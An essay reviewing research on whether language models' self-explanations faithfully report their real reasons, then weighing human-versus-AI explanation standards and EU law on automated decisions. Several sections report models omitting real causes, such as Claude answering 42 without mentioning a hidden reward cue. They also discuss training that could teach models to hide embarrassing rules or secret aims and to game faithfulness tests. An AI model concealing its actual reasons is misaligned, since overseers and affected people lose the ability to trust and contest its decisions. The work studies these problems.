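Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, started with much simpler explanations. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. They treated the word with the largest effect as the correct explanation. For "I hate waking up early", which a model labels as negative, that word might be "hate".

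They trained two sizes of the Tulu 2 model to give such explanations in three styles: naming the word, blanking it out, or replacing it so that the label would change. An explanation passed if editing the text accordingly changed the model's label. Training raised the pass rate in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. On short social media posts, for example, the larger model's rate rose from 14% to 26% for naming a word and from 30% to 60% for replacing one. Training only on the correct labels gave little or no benefit.

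The pass rates are low partly because removing a single word often isn't enough to change a label. Even the explanations that Doi and colleagues constructed as correct answers passed only 30% to 44% of the time.

In this study, only the habit of naming a word carried over reliably to new tasks, and the gains were small. A model trained on social media posts improved by 7 percentage points on pairs of sentences and by 4 on news headlines. Models also carried some skill from one style to another. After learning to name the important word, the larger model was better at replacing it too.

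Doi and colleagues found that the model named words such as "hate" and "sad" for the posts but "Iraq" and "Google" for the headlines, so it had not memorised one list. But someone who knew nothing about the model would also guess that "hate" makes a post negative. The model may have learned which words usually matter in each kind of text, rather than which ones affected its own answers.

### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

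The usual way to separate these possibilities is to train a second model on the same evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) did this with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model learned to judge claims about how its own answers, and the other model's, would change if a prompt were different. Training greatly improved their judgments, even on prompts from a source not used in training. But the other model judged these claims as well as the model they were about, so there was no sign of privileged access.

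A model without privileged access can still give useful reports. If it has learned from thousands of tests how it tends to behave, its reports may be accurate wherever those tests predict its behavior well. They are less likely to reveal an influence that nobody has tested for, which is when a user would most need the model's own account.

Some results suggest that models have an advantage over outsiders in explaining themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trained models to describe features of their internal activity and to predict what would happen if researchers altered that activity or removed parts of the input. Models explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other model was more capable. They usually needed training to do this well.

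*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that models have this advantage but doubts that it is introspection, since a model already uses its own internal representations, while an outside model has to learn to interpret them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, outside models did better the more they resembled the model they were explaining, which fits this account. For someone who only wants accurate explanations, the advantage is useful whatever its source. But this alternative explanation makes the advantage weaker evidence that a model observes its own decisions.

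*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) focuses mainly on resemblance between models. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, and researchers can read this number directly from models whose parameters are public. They can also ask the model which of two sentences is better English. If the model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model.

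The study covered 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random starting point of their training. In the grammar experiment, models compared pairs of sentences that usually differed by one word. In another experiment, they chose the more likely next word in a text. Some texts were nonsense or random strings of words, so that two models would not agree merely because both knew the right answer.

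Similar models predicted one another better than dissimilar ones. But once Song and colleagues accounted for this similarity, a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, although the models did well on both tasks. Their answers about grammar therefore did not seem to draw on the same knowledge they used when writing.

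This is strong evidence about what models do without special training, but it does not rule out that training could create privileged access. Song and colleagues also note that larger commercial models might behave differently. They suggest that a 2024 study by Felix Binder and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because the researchers had not controlled for how similar the models were. In that study, models learned to predict their own answers and did so better than other models trained on the same facts.

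Later research has cast doubt on another apparent success. Comșa and Shanahan had treated a model's correct judgment of its own temperature setting as a minimal form of introspection. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports later research in which models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models.

### Detecting an inserted concept

The best sign that a model can report something outsiders can't see comes from *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), which tested the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers found a pattern for a concept such as love by comparing the model's internal activity when a prompt asked it to talk about love and when it did not. They added that pattern to the model's activity while it processed an opening exchange, then removed it and asked the model whether anyone had inserted a concept.

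The opening exchange was worded the same whether or not the researchers had inserted anything, so another model reading the transcript could not have told the difference. That makes this a much better test than asking a model about a choice it can look up.

When the researchers simply asked, the model almost always said no. The probability that it reported an insertion was 0.2% when there was none and 0.3% when there was one. When they first gave it a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, the probability rose to 39.9% with an insertion but only to 0.8% without one.

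The model could often pick out the inserted concept from a list of nine, at least when the researchers read its guess from a late stage of its internal processing. In the best condition, it identified programming 99.9% of the time and death 89% of the time, but never identified cats or bread. The signal was weaker in the final output, so someone who read only the model's answers could have missed it.

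The wording of the question strongly affected accuracy, and not always in ways that make sense. Accuracy was highest, at 84%, when a vague question followed a long passage of filler text. On a larger Llama model, the helpful document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. Insertions also changed the answers to some unrelated questions that confused the model, though they hardly affected plain factual ones. This makes it hard to know when to believe a model's report that it has noticed something.

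The result is compatible with the findings of Song and colleagues. A strong, artificial change can leave a trace that the model can report, even if a similar model could have given the same answers to ordinary questions about its knowledge. Detecting an inserted concept is also easier than explaining a decision. A model might detect that the concept of death was inserted but be unable to report whether the insertion changed its advice to a patient.

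### Predicting a model's behaviour from its explanations

Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps anyone predict what the model will do, regardless of where the explanation comes from. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the February 2026 study that included the employee who might leave her job, tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of related questions. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and the two questions in a pair usually differed in only one or two facts.

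Explanations raised the accuracy of the five predictor models by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which was 11% to 36.5% of the largest possible improvement. They helped most with diabetes questions, where they achieved an average of 42.8% of the possible improvement, and least with moral dilemmas, where they achieved 6%. The smallest models' explanations misled all five predictors 13% to 15% of the time, roughly twice as often as the larger models' explanations did.

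Part of the shortfall was unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently on different attempts cannot be predicted perfectly. The researchers estimated the best score any predictor could achieve for two of the models. The estimate was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 34.9%. Most of the shortfall for these two models was therefore not due to randomness.

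These were the scores when the predictors read a model's own explanation, and when they read one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The substitutes gave 88% to 95% as much help as a model's own explanation, so most of the benefit came from reasons that another capable model would also have given. The researchers attribute the difference to self-knowledge. Some of it may instead come from reasoning that the model wrote before answering and the outsider never saw, though the Gemma models write no such reasoning and still had a small advantage.

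*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes training models with a reward that scores an explanation by how well an outside judge can use it to predict the model's behaviour. The explanation "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'" would score highly if it were true, even though it describes a poor policy. Unlike a reward for sounding convincing, this one doesn't encourage a model to hide an embarrassing rule, provided the rule affects its behaviour on the test questions.

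### Putting internal activity into words

Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity instead of asking the model for its reasons. A *natural language autoencoder* produces a written description of that activity at a particular moment. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built several for Anthropic's Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

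The activity at one point in a text is a long list of numbers. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns this list into a few short passages of English. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the English and tries to recover the numbers. The two train together, and the verbaliser earns more reward the closer the recovered numbers are to the original ones. The standard score is

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared error of always guessing the mean).

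A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A high score does not require readable English, so the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries that Claude had written of the preceding text, then penalised it for drifting too far from that style.

Descriptions of a model's internal activity can point to causes that the model leaves out. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude answered 42 without mentioning the reward, which did appear in the descriptions. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers would bring a penalty, converted the edited text back into numbers representing internal activity, and used the difference to alter Claude's activity. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often.

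In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. The descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker, so the researchers searched the training data and found faulty examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

The descriptions also contain many false statements, which did not become rarer with training. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes, treat them as hypotheses, and check them by other methods.

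### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem is more fundamental than wrong details, because the reconstructor can recover the numbers from text that identifies an internal state without explaining what that state does.

They imagine describing a state as one that responds to apologetic words and that the model is using to break bad news gently. If the mention of apologetic words is enough to identify the state, the score might barely change if the researchers deleted the claim about bad news or replaced it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Yet a reader would take the claim about bad news as the model's reason.

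Šekrst and Geld contrast this with the experiment in which replacing Texas with California inside Claude changed its answer. If Texas had played no part in the answer, the replacement would not have changed it, and the explanation would have failed.

They are right about the score. Training that rewarded truth should have reduced the rate of false statements, but the rate stayed steady. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but those claims were about the text the model was reading, not about what its internal states were doing. The experiment with odd numbers is stronger evidence because it changed the model's behaviour. Still, Šekrst and Geld note that the altered state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or just a leaning towards certain answers.

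They also object that the advice to check descriptions by other methods works best where it is least needed. Researchers could confirm the story about Russian by finding the faulty training data, but if a description suggests that a model is secretly pursuing some aim, there may be nothing comparable to find. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because a hidden aim should affect behaviour somewhere, and researchers can use a description to decide where to look. Šekrst and Geld in fact suggest using the reconstructor for this. Researchers would change only the part of a description about what a state does, convert both versions into numbers, and alter the model accordingly. If the numbers are the same, the score does not support that part. If they differ, researchers can see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

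### Does training on a test only teach the test?

A model rewarded for passing a test of faithfulness may learn to pass it without learning to report its reasons accurately. For example, it could learn to mention any adverb that seems out of place, or to report weights in the format the examiner expects. The evidence so far does not rule this out. The models that learned to disclose random words mostly failed to disclose a teacher's opinion. GPT-4o improved at reporting preferences that nobody had installed, but the questions had the same form as those in its training and asked about attributes listed in the options.

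Šekrst and Geld say the check must be one that the training could never have adapted to. It must involve a new kind of cause, not just new examples of the same test, and the researchers must know about that cause from something other than the model's report.

Suppose a bank's model has learned to report accurately how much it weights income, debts and savings. Researchers could then install a different kind of influence, such as a tendency to reject applications that arrive late at night. They should do this by altering the model's internal activity while it decides, as in the experiment with inserted concepts, because training the tendency in with examples might also teach the model to talk about it. They would then ask the model "Why did you reject this application?" without suggesting any factors.

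An unaltered copy of the model would answer the same question about the same applications, to show how often it cites the hour when the hour made no difference. A second model would try to explain the altered model's decisions by studying them. If the first model cited the hour only when the tendency was present, and did so more reliably than the second model, it would have learned something more general than how to pass its original test. If the second model did just as well, the bank could still use the explanations, but it could get them by having another model study the decisions.

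## Should AI explanations be held to a higher standard than human ones?

If people often misreport their reasons, it may seem unfair to demand more of AI models. This *parity argument* has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People often cannot explain their decisions faithfully.
2. Others accept their reasons anyway, even for important decisions.
3. AI models can give reasons that are at least as good.
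4. If an explanation is good enough from a person, it is good enough from an AI model.
5. Demanding more of AI models is therefore a double standard.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, gave the argument its fullest statement. They were responding to proposals such as that of a UK House of Lords committee, which opposed using AI for decisions that substantially affect people's lives unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation". The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks, which are hard to interpret. Zerilli and colleagues objected that nobody holds human officials to this standard. A judge may say how much weight she gave each factor in sentencing, but nobody can see how her brain arrived at those weights.

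They also doubted that such detail would help. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three levels of explanation for behaviour: the physical level of atoms and molecules, the design level of parts and their functions, and the intentional level of beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and wants to save for a house, those reasons explain her decision better for most purposes than a description of her neurons would. Zerilli and colleagues want AI systems to give similar explanations, such as which factors counted most or what would have changed the outcome. In one of their examples, a car insurer tells a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest price if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

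Their position is more moderate than it appears in the numbered version. They support a legal right to an explanation, and they think the standard should rise with the stakes, whoever is deciding. They would even accept a stricter standard for AI if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Researchers quoted in the BPS digest draw the opposite conclusion from greater accuracy, arguing that holding the better decision-maker to a stricter standard of transparency may be impractical and even harmful.

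The blogger nostalgebraist applied the parity argument to chains of thought in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024). People leave many influences out of their explanations because they are unaware of some and would need too many words to list the rest. nostalgebraist questions why anyone should expect a language model to do better.

The post also objects to tests in which researchers insert mistakes into a model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes. It describes a hypothetical machine that takes over a woman's voice, makes her say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then lets her finish a sentence about the main language of Paris. The experimenter calls her unfaithful if she says "French".

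This is a good objection to treating every such result as a fault, but it does not apply to hint tests, in which the missing factor did change the answer. In a later note, nostalgebraist admitted misdescribing Turpin's study but kept the post's main conclusions, which are weaker than the parity argument. nostalgebraist recommends reading chains of thought as useful but imperfect evidence, and expects them to become unfaithful if training pushes models to hide their reasoning.

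### Are people and AI models equally opaque?

The evidence supports the first premise's claim that people often misreport their reasons, but no stronger claim. For example, people who chose between homes could report fairly accurately what had mattered to them. Evidence that people and models both sometimes misreport their reasons also does not show that they do so equally often on the same decisions.

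Zerilli and colleagues also wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. That is no longer true. Researchers can rerun a model's decision or alter its internal activity, which they cannot do with a loan officer. Even if a model's explanations are no better than a person's, people have better ways to check the model's.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argued in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. If an algorithm can feasibly be made more transparent than a person, there is some reason to demand more transparency from the algorithm. Similarly, tax inspectors expect a company with electronic accounts to produce records that they would not expect from a street musician.

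On this view, people tolerate unfaithful human explanations partly because they cannot get better ones, so human performance is a poor guide to what would be good enough. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention privacy as a possible reason for the different standards. A manager might object to a device that read her thoughts even if it worked perfectly, but a bank's model presumably has no right to privacy.

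### Faulty designs and unreadable models

Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in two kinds of situation, one of which is when a system has a fault. In 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed, killing 189 people. A sensor had sent false readings of the aircraft's angle, and the software pushed the nose down in response. An explanation at the intentional level could say that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. But to prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor.

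Design explanations matter for people too, because people can also malfunction. Günther and Kasirzadeh discuss a patient whose neurological disorder makes her swear involuntarily. It would be wrong to explain her swearing by saying that she wanted to insult anyone. But design explanations are often unavailable for people, because scientists know too little about how brain states produce beliefs and intentions. People also choose how to design software, which makes them more responsible for its decisions than for those of other people.

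This shows that intentional explanations are sometimes not enough, but not that everyone affected by a decision needs a design explanation. Mainly engineers and accident investigators needed to know about the sensor. After a crash involving pilot error, investigators would likewise consult the flight recorder rather than rely on the pilot's account. The standard in this case seems to depend more on what the explanation is for than on whether a machine made the decision.

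The other situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call *proper black boxes*, systems whose "reasons" nobody can put into words. They imagine a neural network that detects dogs in pictures using 1,200 numbers for the colours of pixels. Along the way, it combines some of them into a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅,

where each x is the value for one pixel. This quantity may help the network find dogs, but it does not correspond to a belief such as "dogs have four legs".

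The statement "the network would have found a dog if the second pixel had been blue" may be true of one picture and false of the next. It would therefore not help anyone predict the network's behaviour in general, which Dennett thinks an intentional explanation must do. Another program could describe the quantity approximately in words, but nobody could check the description without already knowing what the quantity meant. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that only a design explanation remains.

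Fewer systems may be completely unreadable than this example suggests. Researchers have since found recognisable concepts inside language models, such as the "rabbit" that Claude represented before writing its rhyme. But their written descriptions of internal activity still contain many false statements, so checking an approximation is still a problem. A design explanation would not help everyone either. If a bank rejected a loan application because of a quantity like the one above, the formula would be useless to the applicant. The bank would have to explain why it was reasonable to use such a system for loans at all.

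### What people do when they give reasons

People seldom give reasons only to describe what caused their behavior. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for dealing with other people, and that people use reasons to persuade others and justify themselves. If they are right, it is no surprise that stated reasons often differ from real causes. A manager defending her choice looks for reasons her colleagues will accept and has little need for an accurate account of how she made it.

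In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman suggested that invented reasons can also be useful to the person who invents them. People often act from habit, instinct or social custom. If they then work out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, they may adopt them and reason from them later. Someone who has always avoided a certain road out of habit might decide that its traffic is dangerous, and then take more care on similar roads. This explanation is wrong about why they avoided the road, but it may make their later behavior more consistent.

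Some philosophers use a similar idea against the parity argument. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience also commits herself to a standard. If she then hires someone with even less experience, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she may start applying the standard, so that an explanation that was false of her first decision becomes true of later ones. Philosophers call this *mindshaping*.

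Follow-up experiments on choice blindness suggest that defending a choice one never made can change later preferences. When people who had explained choosing a face they had actually rejected saw the same pair again later, they tended to choose that face. In another study, researchers led people to believe that they had given the opposite answer to a political question. Many people's opinions shifted towards the false answer, and the shift was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the false answer.

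Many AI explanation systems cannot work this way, because one program makes the decision and another explains it. Suppose the first program relies mainly on ethnicity to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, while the second attributes those predictions to age. If age and ethnicity are correlated, the explanation may look right much of the time. But explaining the decisions does not change how the first program makes them, so the explanation will stay wrong until someone corrects it.

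When a language model explains itself, the explanation becomes part of the input for its later answers in the same conversation. If a model writes that it ranks applicants by experience, that sentence may influence its next ranking, much as Shkolnikov's models repeated a reason that the text had supplied.

The influence of a model's explanation on its later decisions normally ends with the conversation. A manager can remember the standard she announced the day before, but a model starting a new conversation has no record of what it said unless a developer stores the statement and supplies it again, or trains the model on it. Meanwhile, the same model may be ranking applicants for a thousand other users who never saw the explanation. It might also keep citing experience while ranking by something else, just as biased evaluators can keep praising education while changing how much weight they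 give it.

Mindshaping is also a limited defence of human explanations. An applicant rejected because of her sex gains nothing if the manager judges the next applicant by experience. Living up to one's stated reasons can even entrench a mistake, as it did for people who came to prefer a face because of a card trick. Defenders of mindshaping point out that people seldom accuse one another of contradicting their stated reasons, but few people see enough of a colleague's decisions to notice a contradiction.

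AI explanations can serve some of the other purposes that human reasons serve. They can persuade people, as the experiments on common-sense questions showed. They can also justify a decision, because a good reason is still good whoever gives it. If a bank fairly requires an income of £30,000, an applicant's income of £25,000 justifies turning her down, even if a model wrote the rejection letter.

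But a model cannot be held responsible for its reasons in the way a manager can, by losing her job or her colleagues' trust. Zerilli and colleagues do not think this justifies a stricter standard, because penalties exist to correct bad motives and machines have none. They underestimate the effect of training, which can reward a model for leaving an unwelcome cause out of its explanation. The bank would have to take responsibility instead, by promising to apply the stated rule to later applicants and accepting a penalty if it did not.

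### Similar explanations from different processes

Jessica Hullman (2026), in *The "humans are imperfect reporters too" defense*, objects to treating human and AI explanations as equivalent because both are imperfect. The two may look alike, but there is no solid reason to think that similar processes produce them.

This objection is a serious problem for the parity argument. When a colleague says she chose an applicant for his experience, her listeners judge the statement partly by what they know about people. They know she probably read the CV, may be tired or prejudiced, and would be embarrassed to admit some things. They have much less reason to apply this knowledge to a model, even if it writes the same sentence. Evidence about people therefore cannot establish how far to trust the model's explanation, though this does not show that the explanation is less faithful.

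Hullman also argues that people understand words such as "reasoning" partly through experience. They can sometimes feel the difference between really thinking about a decision and following a familiar pattern, and she worries that comparing only outputs devalues this experience. The feeling may well help people understand what reasoning is, but it does not guarantee that they explain their own decisions accurately. In Morris and colleagues' research, people who thought they had more insight into themselves did not reliably describe their choices better.

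In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Hill argues that even if AI were as transparent as people are, what is hidden in people is more stable, uniform and safe than what is hidden in AI. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, whereas AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. Hill points out that a human official's hidden thought processes will not lead her to turn the universe into paper clips, an example some writers on AI risk use to show how a machine might follow an instruction with disastrous results. More immediately, Hill fears that AI could discriminate in new ways that people do not know to look for.

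The word "safe" is too generous to people, whose familiar prejudices have done enormous harm, but familiarity still helps. Someone investigating a manager's hiring decisions knows to check for bias about sex, race and age, while someone investigating a model's decisions might not think to check whether it responded to a comma. Hill adds that people should not entrust decisions to a new kind of human either, if those humans' minds changed as fast as AI systems do. He therefore bases his standard on how well people know a decision-maker's hidden processes, without assuming that machines are inferior.

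Another difference is scale. Zerilli and colleagues rightly reply that some people, such as supreme court judges, also affect millions, and that high stakes call for more transparency from anyone. But a bank's hundred loan officers each have somewhat different biases, so an applicant who meets an unfair one can try another branch. If one model decides every application, she will meet the same bias at every branch, and the total harm may be greater even if the model is no more biased than the average officer.

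### How institutions check human reasons

The parity argument also assumes that people accept human reasons even though these are unreliable, and in everyday life they often do. Experiments have found that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms, and recruiters rarely explain how they evaluated a candidate. But institutions often have checks on important decisions that do not depend on the decision-maker's honesty or self-knowledge.

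One is appeal, which Zerilli and colleagues emphasise is limited. An appeal court may overturn a judge's use of discretion only on narrow grounds, and it will usually defer to her view of a witness's credibility because she saw the witness in person. The losing party often needs permission to appeal at all. Judges can also decide what outcome would be fair and then search for a precedent to support it, so a well-argued judgment may not describe how they reached their decision.

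Even so, an appeal gives the case to someone else. Running the same model again would not do this, because the second run would probably share the first one's bias. A person or a substantially different model would be a better check.

When people make decisions as a group, they have to defend their views to one another, but Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this guarantees good reasons. They cite a study in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if he gave a reason, even the empty one that he had to make copies. The study suggests that merely requiring people to state reasons may achieve little, although a short request at a photocopier is not much like a committee meeting.

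Cross-examination tests reasons more directly. A lawyer can ask a manager who rejected an applicant about details she has not prepared for, compare her answers with her emails, and ask why she hired someone else with the same supposed weakness. Questioning a language model is less informative in one respect, because many models readily accept a user's suggestions, so a confession may mean little. Unlike a lawyer, however, the questioner can put the same question to many copies of the model, none of which has seen the others' answers.

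Courts also compare a stated reason with how the same person treated others. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), prosecutors had given reasons unrelated to race for rejecting black jurors. The US Supreme Court found that some of these reasons applied equally well to white jurors the prosecutors had accepted, and concluded that the prosecutors had discriminated. This is close to a counterfactual test, although real jurors always differ in more than one respect.

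Statistics can reveal discrimination without anyone examining a stated reason. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the US Supreme Court considered a Texas county where 79.1% of the population was Mexican-American. Over 11 years, the county had summoned 870 people to serve on grand juries, of whom 339 were Mexican-American. Random selection would have produced about 870 × 0.791 ≈ 688. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance alone would typically move this number, was

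√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12.

The actual number was about 349, or 29 standard deviations, below the expected one, a gap that chance could not plausibly explain. The Court noted that a simple denial by the officials who chose the jurors would not have been an adequate answer.

Investigators can do this more precisely with a model, and without waiting 11 years for enough decisions. They can change only the sex or ethnicity in each application, as Matton and colleagues did with the nursing candidates.

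These checks are slow, expensive and unavailable to many of the people who need them, so Zerilli and colleagues are right that much human judgement escapes review. But when the stakes are high, institutions do not treat a sincere reason as sufficient. Treating AI and people alike would therefore mean checking AI decisions too, rather than accepting the reasons that models give.

### What EU law requires

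European law requires more than a plausible reason when a machine makes an important decision by itself. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy.

The company's explanation did not fit this result. It told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and gave her a score indicating very good credit. The Austrian court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this information was wrong, and asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

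The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. This comes close to requiring a faithful explanation, because a company cannot comply by giving a sensible reason that played no part in the decision. The Court said the right is mainly meant to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons that led to it.

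An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended disclosing CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

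The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. CK might learn that she would have received the contract if she had lived at another address. Such an explanation is short and useful, but a customer could not easily check it herself. If a company thinks the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An authority with the formula and other customers' scores could also detect a false explanation much more easily than the customer could.

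This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so the GDPR treats machines differently from people. A human clerk who refused CK a contract would not have to give her this explanation, although other laws sometimes require people to give reasons. The Court of Justice of the European Union justified the right by citing the particular risks of automated processing of personal data.

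Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends to some decisions that people make with the help of AI. It covers most of the "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing job applicants or people's creditworthiness. If a company or public body relies on such a system for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected thinks the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not explicitly require the explanation to describe what the model actually did, though an explanation that misdescribed the system's role would hardly be meaningful.

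It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amendment called the AI Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for AI covered by Annex I, on regulated products. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and warns against assuming that every deadline has moved.

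Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed part of the Act. A company could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until 2 December 2027.

### Which purposes need a faithful explanation?

Much of the disagreement comes from asking for one standard when people want explanations for different purposes. Some purposes require only a *justification*, which shows that a decision was correct or reasonable, whether or not the reasons it gives produced the decision.

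| Purpose | What is needed | Is a good justification enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting whether a decision was correct | The relevant facts and rules | Usually |
| Contesting how someone made it | The factors actually used | No |
| Finding a fault | An accurate account of the part that failed | No |
| Predicting behaviour | What would change the decision | No |
| Detecting a hidden motive | Evidence that does not depend on the explanation | No |

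Suppose a hospital's AI recommends a lower dose of a drug and explains that the patient's kidneys clear it slowly. The doctor can check the kidney test and the guidelines for the drug. If both support the lower dose, she has a good reason to prescribe it, even if the model chose the dose in some other way. If the test result belongs to another patient, she can contest the recommendation without knowing how the model produced it.

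Some philosophers think justifications are enough for nearly every purpose, provided somebody checks that they are consistent. A bank that rejected one applicant for a low credit score but accepted another with the same score would have to explain the difference. Such checks would catch many unfair decisions, but they work less well when a decision-maker can weigh several factors freely. If a male and a female applicant are almost equally qualified, a model can give a respectable reason for choosing either one. It could choose the man every time and still offer a good justification for each decision.

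An applicant who claims a decision was discriminatory therefore needs to know what produced it. CK needed to know this too, because she could not sensibly challenge her credit assessment while the company was telling her that her credit was very good.

Finding a fault also requires a faithful account, sometimes at the level of design. A convincing justification can make the fault harder to find because engineers may stop looking. If a medical model reads the wrong column of a patient's record but happens to recommend a suitable drug, the recommendation is justified, but the fault remains and may lead to an unsuitable recommendation for the next patient. However, engineers do not need the model to explain itself if they can find the mistake in its logs or by testing it.

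An explanation used for prediction has to identify what would change the decision, but it does not have to describe the mechanism. The insured driver only needs to know that driving less at night would lower her price. An explanation that cites the wrong factor may predict well for a while, as when age stands in for ethnicity in predictions about prisoners. But it will fail for people who do not fit the usual link between the two factors, and those people may most need an accurate answer.

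Hidden motives are the hardest case, because the explanation itself is under suspicion. A faithful explanation would reveal the motive, but an investigator cannot tell from the wording whether an explanation is faithful. She can still check it with a counterfactual test. If a model's stated reason for ranking one applicant above another is experience, but swapping their years of experience never changes the ranking, she knows that experience did not decide it and can look for what did.
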